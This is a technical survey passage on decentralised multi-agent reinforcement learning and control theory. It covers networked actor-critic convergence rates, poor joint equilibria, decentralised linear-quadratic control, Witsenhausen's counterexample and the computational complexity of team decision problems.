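A proof of convergence with probability one does not show how long learning takes. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms*, gave what they describe as the first finite-time analysis of a decentralised actor-critic that learns from states in the order they occur. Their algorithm removes most of the moving-target problem with a double loop. Before each policy step, the agents hold their policies fixed and run a series of distributed TD updates, each on a batch of samples, followed by extra rounds of averaging to bring their critics closer to agreement. The agents then estimate the policy gradient from another batch.

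To bring the expected squared gradient below ε, the agents need about 1/ε policy steps and batches of about 1/ε samples. All other loops grow only with ln(1/ε). The total is of order

ε⁻²·ln(1/ε) samples and ε⁻¹·ln(1/ε) communication rounds.

Reducing ε tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many samples but only about ten times as many rounds, ignoring logarithms. The features limit how small ε can be, because the critic's approximation error remains in the bound.

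The agents in this algorithm see the global state but not one another's actions. They average the rewards themselves over several rounds instead of learning a reward model. Each agent first multiplies its reward by 1 plus random noise to disguise it, though a reward of zero remains zero. The noise largely cancels over the batch. Each message in these rounds has to carry one number for every sample in the batch, so the round count understates the traffic.

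The policy step uses samples from a system that resets to its starting distribution with probability 1−γ at every step, which means once every ten steps on average when γ = 0.9. These resets are possible in a simulator but not on a power grid.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Luo and Li, 2022) presents an algorithm that needs no double loop, large batches or restarts. Actors, critics and reward models all take one step per sample, and their step sizes shrink at the same rate. The algorithm still needs only about ε⁻² samples, up to logarithmic factors. An additional error proportional to (1−γ)² remains because the agents learn from one uninterrupted run but maximise a discounted return.

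The proof tracks the squared error of the critics and reward models minus the return J. A policy step moves the critics' target and so increases their error. Luo and Li show that the target changes smoothly with the policy and that, apart from smaller terms, the increase in error is at most a fraction of the gain in J from a step of that size. A large policy step therefore raises the return enough to offset the added critic error, while a small step adds little error.

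Luo and Li split the critics' error into the disagreement between agents and the distance of the average critic from its target. The disagreement stays small enough even if the agents average only once every K^(1/4) steps in a run of K steps. The algorithm then needs about ε^(−1.5) communication rounds to reach accuracy ε. It is simpler than the double loop but needs more communication at high accuracy. Its error bound shrinks like T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, whereas the 2026 bound for agents with local states shrinks like T^(−2/5) and comes from an algorithm with two time scales.

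| | Who acts | What every agent sees | What neighbours exchange | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QD-learning | A remote controller | State and action | Q-table entries | Best Q-function, no rate |
| Distributed TD learning | The agents, with fixed policies | State | Value weights | Value of those policies, squared error about 1/k after k steps |
| Actor-critic of 2018 | The agents | State and all actions | Critic weights | Near a stationary point, no rate |
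| Chen and colleagues | The agents | State | Critic weights, noisy rewards | Near a stationary point, about ε⁻² samples and ε⁻¹ rounds |
| Luo and Li | The agents | State and all actions | Weights of critics and reward models | Near a stationary point, about ε⁻² samples and ε^(−1.5) rounds |

Luo and Li also give a version for noisy rewards, in which agents do not need to see each other's actions but must communicate at every step.

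For noisy, non-convex consensus optimisation, the bound of Yuan, Huang and colleagues has the same powers, ε⁻² for samples and ε⁻¹ for rounds, so the sequential problem now matches consensus optimisation in its dependence on ε. But their bound grows with 1/√g and has a nearly matching lower bound, and N agents share the samples between them. The actor-critic results are only upper bounds. In Chen and colleagues' algorithm, the number of averaging rounds per policy step grows roughly with 1/g, as in plain averaging. As with fixed policies on a shared system, adding agents does not generally reduce the number of samples needed. The actor-critic proofs also require one mixing rate for all policies, as does the 2026 analysis.

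Both papers extend their methods to the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly it changes the action probabilities. Chen and colleagues prove that after about ε⁻³ samples, the gap to the best possible return is at most ε plus approximation errors. Luo and Li's single-timescale version needs about ε⁻⁶ samples. The approximation errors matter more for a team than for a single agent, because one of them is the error in representing the advantage as a sum of separate functions, one per agent. The shared battery loses two steps only if both agents draw, and no such sum can represent that, however good the features are. At p = q = 0.5, the best sum still has a mean squared error of 0.11 in the charged state. The bound on the distance from the global optimum can therefore be small only if the agents' actions interact weakly.

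Most of these guarantees came years after their counterparts for one-stage problems. Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans analysed distributed gradient methods in 1986, and the distributed subgradient method had a convergence rate in 2009. Networked Q-learning was proved to converge in 2012, without a rate, and the actor-critic was proved to converge in 2018. Finite-time bounds followed in 2019 for distributed TD learning with correlated samples and in 2022 for the actor-critic, whereas Scaman and colleagues had published optimal algorithms for smooth, strongly convex costs in 2017. The lag is much shorter when both problems are non-convex, because Yuan and colleagues' nearly matching bounds also date from 2022. The dates are weak evidence of difficulty, since they also depend on when researchers became interested.

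### Agents that do not see the whole state

All these methods assume that every agent sees the same state. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) drops this assumption. Each agent sees only its own observation, action and reward. Agents communicate only during training, between episodes, over links that change at random.

Averaging critic weights is no longer enough. Two agents with identical weights but different observations compute different values for the same moment, so agreement on the weights is not agreement on the team's value. The agents in their method, DNA-MARL, therefore average the targets. For every step t of an episode, agent i computes

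y_i(t) = r_i(t+1) + γ·V_i(o_i(t+1)),

where o_i is its observation and V_i a slightly older copy of its critic. Several rounds of averaging with neighbours bring each y_i(t) close to the team's mean for that step. Each agent then fits its critic to the averaged targets and uses the difference between target and critic as the advantage in its policy update.

The agents also occasionally average the weights of their critics and policies. This speeds up learning, but it requires the agents to have the same kinds of observations and actions. Agents with the same policy weights can still act differently because they receive different observations.

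Varela and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In the three foraging tasks, agents see only two squares in each direction and can pick up a fruit only if their combined level is high enough. In Adversary, two agents protect a landmark from a third. In Spread, three agents move to landmarks without colliding. In Tag, three slow predators chase a faster prey, and only the predator that catches it gets a reward. The table gives the average return per episode over ten training runs, taken at the best of 41 checkpoints. Using the best checkpoint slightly overstates every method's performance.

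| Task | Central training | DNA-MARL | Averaging critic weights only | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Adversary | 17.39 | 17.68 | 16.46 | 16.30 |
| Spread | −92.19 | −91.96 | −93.49 | −94.39 |
| Tag | 26.63 | 26.09 | 19.63 | 19.10 |

The centrally trained agents share one critic, which receives all observations and the team's reward. DNA-MARL differs significantly from them only in the easy foraging task. The method that averages only critic weights, adapted from the second algorithm of 2018, does worse in all three foraging tasks than agents that never communicate. Part of DNA-MARL's advantage over this method could come from averaging the policies. But when the steps were added one at a time in the hard foraging task and in Tag, averaging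 the targets improved the returns before policy averaging was added.

Varela and colleagues get weaker results when they apply the same idea to Q-learning. In Tag, the networked Q-learners score 15.77, compared with 15.54 without communication and 23.27 for a centrally trained method that represents the team's Q-function as a sum of one function per agent. The guarantees for linear critics and a shared state do not cover either version of DNA-MARL, so the evidence for it comes from these simulations, which have at most four learning agents.

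## Why separate policies can settle on a poor joint policy

Networked actor-critic algorithms are guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, and better critics would not improve that guarantee much. Each agent changes only its own part of the joint policy, and it judges every change as if the other agents will keep their policies fixed. Each agent can therefore be doing the best it can given the others' policies, while together they earn much less than they would if they all changed at once. Zhang and colleagues show this in their 2026 paper on agents with local states, using examples small enough to solve by hand.

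### A trap with a single state

Two agents each choose between actions a and b. The team earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. If agent 1 chooses a with probability p and agent 2 does so with probability q, the expected reward is

J = 2pq + (1−p)(1−q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

The best joint policy is p = q = 1, which earns 2. The gradient of J is 3q − 1 in p and 3p − 1 in q. If p and q are both below one third, each agent gains by choosing a less often, so both move towards p = q = 0, where the team earns 1. If agent 1 alone then chooses a with probability p, the team's reward falls to 1 − p. The same is true for agent 2, so neither agent gains by changing its policy alone, although both would gain by switching to a together. If the agents follow the gradient in equal, small steps, they reach p = q = 0 from every start with p + q below 2/3, which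 is 22 per cent of possible starts.

A central controller avoids this problem because it can assign a probability to each of the four joint actions. Its expected reward is twice the probability of (a, a) plus the probability of (b, b). This is linear in the probabilities, so following the gradient leads to the best joint action from any start. The controller can also play (a, a) half the time and (b, b) half the time, which earns 1.5. No product policy can produce that distribution. If each agent independently chooses a half the time, they differ half the time and earn only 0.75. J is linear in each of p and q when the other is fixed, but it is not concave in the two together.

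The example has one state, so actions have no later consequences and the horizon doesn't matter. The agents get stuck only because their policies are separate. Agents in a one-stage problem could get stuck in the same way if they chose independently and each adjusted only its own probability. In consensus optimisation, the agents can avoid this by agreeing on a whole joint action, which is easy with four joint actions but not with the million or so that twenty batteries have.

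Zhang and colleagues also construct a version with dynamics. Each agent has a safe state, where it receives a reward of 1 per step by staying, and can leave for a waiting state, where it receives nothing. If both agents are waiting, each is likely to move to a state with a reward of 10. The team averages 6.18 per step if both always try to leave and 1.87 if both always try to stay. But when both nearly always stay, an agent that leaves slightly more often usually waits alone and receives nothing. Its loss is proportional to the small change in its policy, while the chance that the two agents meet depends on the product of two small probabilities. The gradient therefore leads both agents back to staying. With dynamics, the team loses more reward by settling on the poor policy, but the mechanism is the same as with one state.

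### A zero gradient at the worst policy

At p = q = 0 in the first example, no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Zhang and colleagues call the most that an agent could gain this way the Nash gap, so the gap here is zero. A stationary point does not guarantee a zero Nash gap if agents see only part of the state.

In the counterexample, agent 2 makes no decisions and occupies one of three positions in a row: left, middle or right. At each step, agent 1 pushes it one position to the left with probability p and to the right otherwise. A push against either end has no effect. The team earns 1 whenever agent 2 is at an end, so agent 1 should always push in the same direction. However, agent 1 cannot see where agent 2 is.

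If p is one half, agent 2 spends a third of the time in each position and the team earns 2/3 per step. Compared with agent 1's average action, a push to the left yields 1/3 more reward when agent 2 is on the left, 1/3 less when it is on the right, and the same when it is in the middle. These effects cancel, so the gradient is zero. The team would earn more at p = 1/4, where the reward is 10/13 (about 0.77), and the reward approaches 1 as p approaches zero.

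An exact Q-function would not help, because the effects cancel even when agent 1 knows all three. Agent 1 would have to see agent 2's position to push left in one place and right in another.

The average reward is 1 − p(1−p)/(1 − p(1−p)), which is lowest at p = 1/2, so the gradient is zero at the worst policy. Random errors in the gradient would soon move agent 1 away from it, so this example is less of a danger in practice than the trap with two actions. It matters for proofs, because an algorithm that provably reaches a stationary point may have reached a policy that one agent could improve by itself.

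For a single agent that sees the whole state, every stationary point of the average reward is a global optimum, provided that the system moves among its states as the policy gradient theorem requires. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof of this result.

### Rewarding randomness

To restore a global guarantee, Zhang and colleagues change the objective. They add ι·H to the average reward, where ι is a positive weight and

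H = −Σ_i Σ_s ω_i(s) · Σ_a π_i(a|s)·log π_i(a|s).

The inner sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of agent i's choice in local state s. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if all its actions are equally likely. The weights ω_i(s) are constants that do not depend on how often the agent visits each state, so each agent can compute the gradient of its own entropy term exactly from its own policy, without exchanging messages with other agents.

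The entropy term is concave in the action probabilities. If ι times the smallest weight ω exceeds a bound on the curvature of J, the sum of J and the entropy term is also concave, and the poor local optima disappear. The agents then approach the best value of this new objective. After T steps with shrinking step sizes, their expected gap from that value is of order (log T)/√T, plus errors from the features and from ignoring distant agents. This bound holds for the final policy, not just for the best or average policy of the run.

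The proof also requires that every action's probability stay above a fixed positive minimum, that one mixing rate hold for all policies, and that influence between agents fade geometrically with their distance in the network. The condition on ι is the most restrictive. The table below shows its effect in the two-action example, where any ι above 0.75 makes the objective concave.

| Weight ι | p and q at the new optimum | Team's reward J |
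|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

With ι = 1, the agents avoid the trap but earn a third less than the best policy would. With ι = 1.5, they earn less than they would in the trap. The theorem uses a cautious bound on the curvature of the entropy and would require ι above 1.5 in this example. Slowly reducing ι afterwards would lead the agents to p = q = 1 here, but the theorem covers only a constant, strong weight. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as a remedy, not a universal fix.

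### One controller of a linear system

In linear systems with quadratic costs, separate policies cause a different kind of trouble, which does depend on dynamics. The state x and the control input u are vectors that follow

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t),

and the cost is the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all future steps, where Q and R are positive definite matrices. Engineers call the task of minimising this cost the linear quadratic regulator. The best central policy has the form u = −K·x, where K is a matrix of gains. The cost is finite only if K is stabilising, which means that the state dies away from any starting point.

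The cost is not a convex function of K, but *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) proves that gradient descent on K still reaches the global optimum efficiently. This also works when A and B are unknown and the gradients are estimated from simulated runs, and the number of samples needed grows only polynomially.

A survey by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, gives two reasons for this success. The cost goes to infinity as K approaches the edge of the stabilising set, so descent with suitable step sizes stays inside the set. The cost also satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, so every stationary point is a global optimum. The stabilising gains also form one connected set, as *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019)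 shows for continuous time. So an infinite horizon and a non-convex cost do not by themselves prevent a learner from finding the best policy.

### Controllers in separate pieces

With several agents, each sees only some components of the state, so K must have zeros in certain places. This restriction can break the stabilising set into pieces. A made-up system in continuous time shows how:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂ + u₁ and dx₂/dt = u₂.

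Without control, x₂ never changes. Agent 1 sets u₁ but sees only x₂, so its policy is u₁ = k·x₂. Agent 2 sets u₂ but sees only x₁, so its policy is u₂ = m·x₁. The state decays to zero exactly when (1 + k)·m is negative, so the agents must choose either k > −1 and m < 0, or k < −1 and m > 0.

Let the cost be the integral of x₁² + x₂² + u₁² + u₂², averaged over independent starting values with variance 1. The best controller with negative m has k = 0 and m = −0.75, and its cost is 3.36. The best controller with positive m has k = −1.73 and m = 0.88, and its cost is 9.13. If the agents start near the second controller and change their gains gradually, they can reach the first only by passing through k = −1 or m = 0, where x₂ no longer decays to zero and the cost is infinite.

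A central controller can avoid this barrier because it observes both components. It can set u₂ = −x₂, which keeps the system stable while m passes through zero. Its lowest cost is 1.54.

Ding, Feng and Lavaei (2019), in *Aggressive Local Search for Constrained Optimal Control Problems with Many Local Minima*, study chain-shaped systems in which each control input depends on a single component of the state. With n components, the set of stabilising controllers splits into at least F_n separate pieces, where F_n is the nth Fibonacci number (F_0 = F_1 = 1). That is at least 3 pieces for n = 3, 89 for n = 10 and 10,946 for n = 20. Each piece has its own local minimum because the cost goes to infinity at its edge.

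This difficulty depends on the horizon. If only the cost up to the next state counted, that cost would be a convex quadratic function of K, whichever entries of K had to be zero. Every K would have a finite cost, so there would be no stability condition. Agents who knew A and B could then find the best gains by consensus optimisation. Over an infinite horizon, finding the best decentralised K is NP-hard in general, although convex formulations exist for some systems, such as hierarchical ones. The best decentralised policy may not even be linear, as Witsenhausen's problem shows.

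### Local search from a stabilising start

An algorithm that takes small steps can at best find a local minimum in the piece where it starts. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Control* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presents a distributed method with this limitation. Its agents do not know A and B, and each sees only its own cost and part of the state.

1. Every agent adds a small random change D_i to its gains K_i.
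2. The system restarts from zero and runs for a fixed number of steps with the changed gains.
3. During the run, each agent keeps a running average of its own costs and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' values. At the end, all agents have nearly the same estimate of the team's cost.
4. Each agent moves its original gains K_i in the direction opposite to D_i, by an amount proportional to the estimated cost.

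Random changes that lead to high costs produce larger moves in the opposite direction, and on average these moves follow the negative gradient. As in the networked actor-critic algorithms, the agents average their estimates of a common quantity but keep separate policies. An agent sends each neighbour one number per round, plus some others to scale the random changes.

With probability at least 0.7, which repeated runs can raise, all the controllers stabilise the system and their average squared gradient is at most ε. For n_K gains, N agents, n state components and a spectral gap g, the number of steps needed is of order

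(n_K³/ε⁴) · max(n·β², N/g),

where β depends on the system and the starting controller. Reducing ε tenfold thus takes 10,000 times as many samples, compared with about 100 times as many for the best networked actor-critic bounds. This is an upper bound for one particular method, which estimates the gradient from costs alone.

The agents must start with a stabilising controller. Li and colleagues note that the choice of this controller heavily affects the result, because the method explores only the piece that contains it. In their simulation, agents controlled the air supply of four zones in a building and brought the temperatures close to the desired 22 degrees after 250 iterations of 300 one-minute steps each. This would have taken at least 52 days in a real building.

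Larger steps can jump from one piece to another. Ding and colleagues tested this in a system with three pieces, only one of which contained the global optimum. In 10,000 runs from random starts, Newton's method escaped from one of the poor pieces to the best one 586 times with an initial trial step of 1, and 6,674 times with an initial trial step of 5 and more gradual reductions. It never escaped from the other poor piece with either setting. Larger steps can also jump out of the best piece.

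Ding and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, a sequence of downhill moves leads from almost every start to the global optimum. But the proof uses the location of the optimum to choose the moves, so it does not give the agents a practical way to find it. Agents that tried large steps on a real power grid would also risk making the grid unstable.

### Shortening the horizon and lengthening it again

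Feng and Lavaei (2019), in *Escaping Locally Optimal Decentralized Control Polices via Damping*, join the pieces by temporarily changing the system. They subtract c times the identity matrix from A, which makes every component of the state decay faster by itself. In continuous time, this damping has the same effect on the cost as discounting the original system's cost at time t by e^(−2ct), so more damping means a shorter effective horizon. In the two-agent example, the stability condition becomes (1 + k)·m < c(1 + c), so any positive c joins the two pieces.

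Their main example has four state components and at least five pieces. They found five different local optima from 1,000 random starts. They then raised c from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.002, starting each search from the previous solution. All five searches had reached the same solution by about c = 0.2, where the discount reduces the weight of a cost by a factor of e every 2.5 units of time. From there the agents can lower c back to zero and may reach a better controller than the one they started with.

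For certain patterns of zeros and control costs, Feng and Lavaei prove that only one local optimum remains when the damping c is large enough. They do not prove that following this optimum as the damping is reduced leads to the global optimum, or even to a stabilising controller. In 92 of 100 random systems with three components, they found only one local optimum even before adding damping. In some of the others, the best solution at high damping was not the best at low damping, and one search returned to its starting point by a different route.

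### Letting agents see one another's actions

A controller with zeros in fixed places may be unable to match the best central controller even at its global optimum. Liu, Jing and Wang (2026), in *Action-Dependent Policies for Multi-Agent Linear Quadratic Regulation*, enlarge the set of policies by letting agents act in a fixed order within each step. An agent can then respond to the inputs of some of the agents before it:

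u = −K·x + L·u,

where L contains the weights on those inputs. Solving for u gives an effective gain of (I − L)⁻¹K, which can have non-zero entries where K has zeros. An agent's input depends on the states it has seen, so other agents can learn something about those states from the input.

Suppose there are N agents, each with n state components and m inputs. The agents can represent almost every central controller if each agent sees at least nN state components and other agents' inputs in total, counting its own state components. The first agent in the order sees no inputs, so it must see the whole state.

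In one example, each of two agents sees its own state, and agent 2 also sees agent 1's input. Without this extra information, the best controller has a cost of 0.3813. With it, the search stopped at 0.2416, compared with 0.2302 for the best central controller. By then, agent 1's gain had fallen to 0.012 and agent 2 was multiplying agent 1's input by 22.8, so agent 1 was using its input mainly as a signal. The cost can fall further, towards 0.2404, only if the signal keeps getting weaker and the multiplier keeps growing, so the gradient method never converges. Agent 2 would also multiply any error in reading the signal.

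Liu and colleagues restore convergence by penalising the size of L. A small penalty raises the optimal cost slightly. In a simulation with six agents, the ordinary decentralised controller had a cost of 130.1, while a controller with 14 of the 15 possible links for sharing inputs reached the central optimum of 92.0. However, the stabilising set can still have separate pieces, and convergence to the central optimum is proved only from a starting point close to it. The method also computes its gradients from a known model of the system.

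Letting agent 2 see agent 1's action before choosing its own would also help in the game with two actions. Agent 2 could answer a with a, which would not lower the reward while agent 1 always chooses b. Agent 1 would then gain by switching to a. However, agent 2 would have to wait for agent 1 in every step.

### Agents with their own interests

In a Markov game, where each agent maximises its own return, the aim is usually an equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents' actions are drawn jointly at random, and no agent can gain by ignoring the draw and committing to its own strategy. Agents can approach one in a one-stage game by learning independently, because if each keeps its average regret near zero, their joint play over time approximates such an equilibrium. In Markov games, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that finding one with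 policies that depend only on the current state is PPAD-hard, even for two players and γ = 1/2. This makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-stage game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The proof uses games in which only one player moves in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate and every coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the problem remains hard when a single player controls the state and each player has two actions. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) connects this hardness to learning by turning the joint play of low-regret learners in a Markov game into an approximate Nash equilibrium of a one-stage game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reports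 that if policies may also depend on the time step, a decentralised algorithm can learn a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

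## When agents know different things

Unlike the agents in a networked multi-agent MDP, real agents rarely see the whole state. For example, a battery's controller may measure only the voltage at its own house. Control theorists call what each agent knows each time it acts the information structure. With some information structures, an agent's action changes both the system and what the other agents can find out about it. The best action may then be one that also passes information to the other agents. This makes good policies hard to find even when the agents already know the dynamics, the costs and one another's policies, and so have nothing to learn.

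### A team that acts once

Consider first a made-up problem without dynamics. Two generators have to cover an imbalance x between demand and supply, which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Generator i sees only its own measurement y_i, which is x plus an independent normal error with variance 1, and then changes its output by u_i. The team's cost is

(x − u₁ − u₂)² + u₁² + u₂².

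Each generator needs a rule that gives an output for every possible measurement. Suppose generator 2 uses the linear rule u₂ = a·y₂. Generator 1's best estimate of x is y₁/2, which is also its best prediction of y₂. Its best response is u₁ = (1 − a)·y₁/4, which is also linear. The two rules are best responses to each other at a = 1/5, where the expected cost is 0.60. If the generators exchanged measurements first, each would use uᵢ = (y₁ + y₂)/9, and the expected cost would be 0.56.

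Roy Radner proved in 1962 that linear rules are best for all one-stage teams with linear observations, normal noise and a strictly convex quadratic cost. The proof relies on convexity. Averaging two pairs of rules averages their outputs for every pair of measurements, and the cost of an average is at most the average of the costs. Two agents that each respond optimally to the other's rule have therefore found the best pair, unlike the two agents that got stuck on action b. The generators could find their coefficients by consensus optimisation, since the expected cost is (1 − a₁ − a₂)² + 3a₁² + 3a₂².

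This argument works because the rules do not affect the measurements. Yüksel (2020), in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*, calls a team with this property static. A team is dynamic if any decision maker's action affects what another observes. An agent that acts several times counts as several decision makers.

### Witsenhausen's two-stage problem

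In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a dynamic problem with only two decisions. The state x₀ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Agent 1 sees it exactly and adds u₁, so that the state becomes x₁ = x₀ + u₁. Agent 2 sees y = x₁ + n, where n is normal noise with standard deviation 1, and subtracts u₂. The team's cost is the expected value of

w²·u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²,

where w is the control weight. Agent 1 has perfect information but pays for acting, while agent 2 acts for free but has only a noisy reading. The system is linear, the noise is normal and the cost is quadratic, as in Radner's theorem. Witsenhausen nevertheless showed that non-linear rules can be better than every linear one.

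Researchers usually study the case σ = 5 and w = 0.2. If agent 1 does nothing, agent 2's best estimate leaves an error of 0.962. If agent 1 cancels the whole state, the penalty for its action is 0.04·25 = 1. Under the best linear rules, agent 1 keeps either 95.8 or 4.2 per cent of the state. Both choices give a total penalty of 0.96, which is barely better than doing nothing.

Witsenhausen's alternative is for agent 1 to move every positive state to +5 and every negative one to −5. Agent 2 can then almost always tell from its noisy reading which of the two values the state has, and it removes that value nearly exactly. Agent 1 thus uses the state to signal to agent 2. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) uses the term indirect communication for actions that inform other agents through what those agents observe.

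More levels make agent 1's moves shorter, but levels that are too close together are hard for agent 2 to tell apart. The best rules found so far have seven main levels, near 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. If x₀ is 7, for example, agent 1 lowers it to about 6.5, which adds only 0.01 to the cost function. Agent 2 may then read 7.4, but it knows the levels and subtracts about 6.5.

| Agent 1's rule | Cost of agent 1's actions | Error left by agent 2 | Total cost |
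|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule, keeping 95.8 per cent | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two levels at ±5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Two levels at ±4 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| Seven levels, with slightly sloping steps | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.167 |

The last row is a 2001 result of Lee, Lau and Ho, as reported in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025). With the same seven levels, Telsang and colleagues obtained a cost of 0.1669, compared with 0.1673 for the older rule. However, they estimated their cost from 600,000 random samples, and their estimates for the linear and two-level rules are off by 0.0013 and 0.0007, so a difference of 0.0004 does not show that their rule is better.

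Non-linear rules can have a much larger advantage than in this case. With σ = 100 and w = 0.01, the best linear rule has a cost of 0.9999. Rounding the state to the nearest multiple of 10 gives a cost of about 0.0009, less than a thousandth of that.

The problem can also be rewritten as a one-stage problem by treating y as pure noise that agent 1 cannot influence, and multiplying the cost by exp(x₁y − x₁²/2) to correct for this. Yüksel shows that a large class of dynamic teams can be rewritten in this way. The new problem is static, but the difficulty has moved from the dynamics to the cost, which is no longer convex in x₁, so Radner's theorem does not apply.

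### Where linear rules are optimal

For more than fifty years, nobody knew exactly for which values of σ and w linear rules were optimal. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved the answer in October 2026. If σ is at most 1/2, linear rules are optimal for every positive w. For larger σ, they are optimal exactly when w is at least

w_c = (2 − q)·√(1 − q²),

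where q is the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²·q·(2 − q)·(1 + q)² = 1. The threshold w_c is about 1.57 at σ = 1 and 1.88 at σ = 2, and it approaches 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5, q is about 0.0194 and w_c about 1.98, roughly ten times the weight of 0.2 in the usual example. With a weight of 1.98, acting is so expensive that agent 1 leaves 99.96 per cent of the state as it is.

The proof relies on rare, extreme states. Under a linear rule, the cost of such a state grows with its square. Suppose agent 1 instead moves all states above some very large T to a single point cT, with c slightly above 1, and agent 2 subtracts cT whenever its reading is close to cT. This lowers the expected cost if cT is close enough to T that the moves add little cost, but large enough that ordinary states rarely produce a reading near it. If the linear rule keeps a share λ of the state, c must lie between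 √(λ² + 1/σ²) and 1 + √(1 − λ). Lu and Li prove that the linear rule is better than any other when no such c exists.

The gain from such rare states can be too small to find numerically. Lu and Li searched for better rules at 192 combinations of σ and w, and found them at 39 of the 106 below the threshold and none of the 86 above it. Telsang and colleagues concluded from nearly equal costs that linear rules were optimal at σ = 1 and w = 1, but the theorem shows that they are not. The theorem establishes where linear rules are exactly optimal, but a linear rule just below the threshold may still be almost as good as the best one.

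Lu and Li also prove that below the threshold, no optimal rule for agent 1 is "tame". Tame functions include polynomials, roots, exponentials, logarithms, and functions made of finitely many such pieces. Formally, a tame function belongs to a system in which every definable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. A sine wave along the whole line is not tame, because it crosses zero infinitely often.

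If a tame rule grows at most in proportion to the state, the ratio x₁/x₀ must converge as x₀ grows. Lu and Li show that below the threshold, this ratio does not converge under an optimal rule. Therefore, no rule with finitely many steps and no neural network with finitely many units of the standard types can be exactly optimal there.

Tame rules with enough steps can still come as close to the lowest cost as one likes, and Lu and Li do not claim otherwise. At σ = 5, only about three states in a million lie more than half a step beyond the outermost of the seven levels, so what the rule does with them hardly affects the cost. An agent that learns its rule with a neural network cannot represent the exact optimum, but its cost need not be much higher. Local optima may give it more trouble, since the problem is not convex.

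### When linear rules return

Suppose agent 2 also knows x₀. Since it knows agent 1's rule, it can work out x₁ exactly. If agent 1 does nothing and agent 2 subtracts x₀, the cost is zero, so agent 1 no longer has any reason to use its action as a message.

Ho and Chu proved a general version in 1972. An information structure is partially nested if, whenever one agent's action affects another's observation, the second agent knows everything the first knew when it acted. The second agent can then calculate the action and subtract its effect from the observation. The remainder does not depend on any agent's rule, so the team is static again and its cost is still convex. Linear rules are therefore optimal when the dynamics are linear, the noise is normal and the costs are quadratic. In a network, agents that pass on everything they observe have a partially nested information structure if their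 messages travel at least as fast as the effects of their actions.

Linear rules can also be optimal because of the cost function. Lu and Li cite an earlier result that linear rules are optimal in a family of such two-stage problems if the cost contains no product of the two agents' decisions. For example, agent 2 may have to estimate the original x₀ from a noisy reading of agent 1's signal, while the cost rises with the strength of that signal. Agent 2 still does not know what agent 1 knew, but the best signal is proportional to x₀. In Witsenhausen's problem, agent 2 has to match the state that agent 1 produced, so agent 1 can reduce the error by making that state easier to recognise.

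### How hard the best rules are to compute

To compare problems with more steps, computer scientists assume a known model and finite numbers of states, actions and observations. They then ask how quickly the worst-case computing time grows with the size of the problem.

Split information makes even a one-stage problem hard. Suppose two agents each receive a random node of a graph and must name one of three colours without talking. They lose if they have the same node but name different colours, or if they have neighbouring nodes but name the same colour. They can avoid ever losing only if the whole graph can be coloured with those three colours so that neighbours always differ. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. A proposed colouring is easy to check, but no known algorithm always finds the answer in polynomial time, and most experts believe none exists.

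Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, discuss the general problem with two agents and one stage, which is NP-complete even if each agent has only four possible decisions and every cost is 0 or 1. They prove the same for a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem. Smooth costs do not help in general. For observations and decisions between 0 and 1, they show that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within ε of the optimum in time polynomial in 1/ε for all costs with a fixed limit on their slope. By contrast, a single controller of a smooth non-linear system can usually reach this accuracy in polynomial time by dividing the states into a fine enough grid.

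Consensus optimisation avoids this difficulty because the agents look for a single vector rather than rules for responding to private observations. Some one-stage problems are therefore much harder than consensus optimisation, even though the agents' actions have no later consequences.

Dynamics make the worst case harder still. If a single agent sees the whole state and has a fixed number of steps, it can find the best action for each state in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step. If it sees only part of the state, it may need to remember its whole history of observations. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

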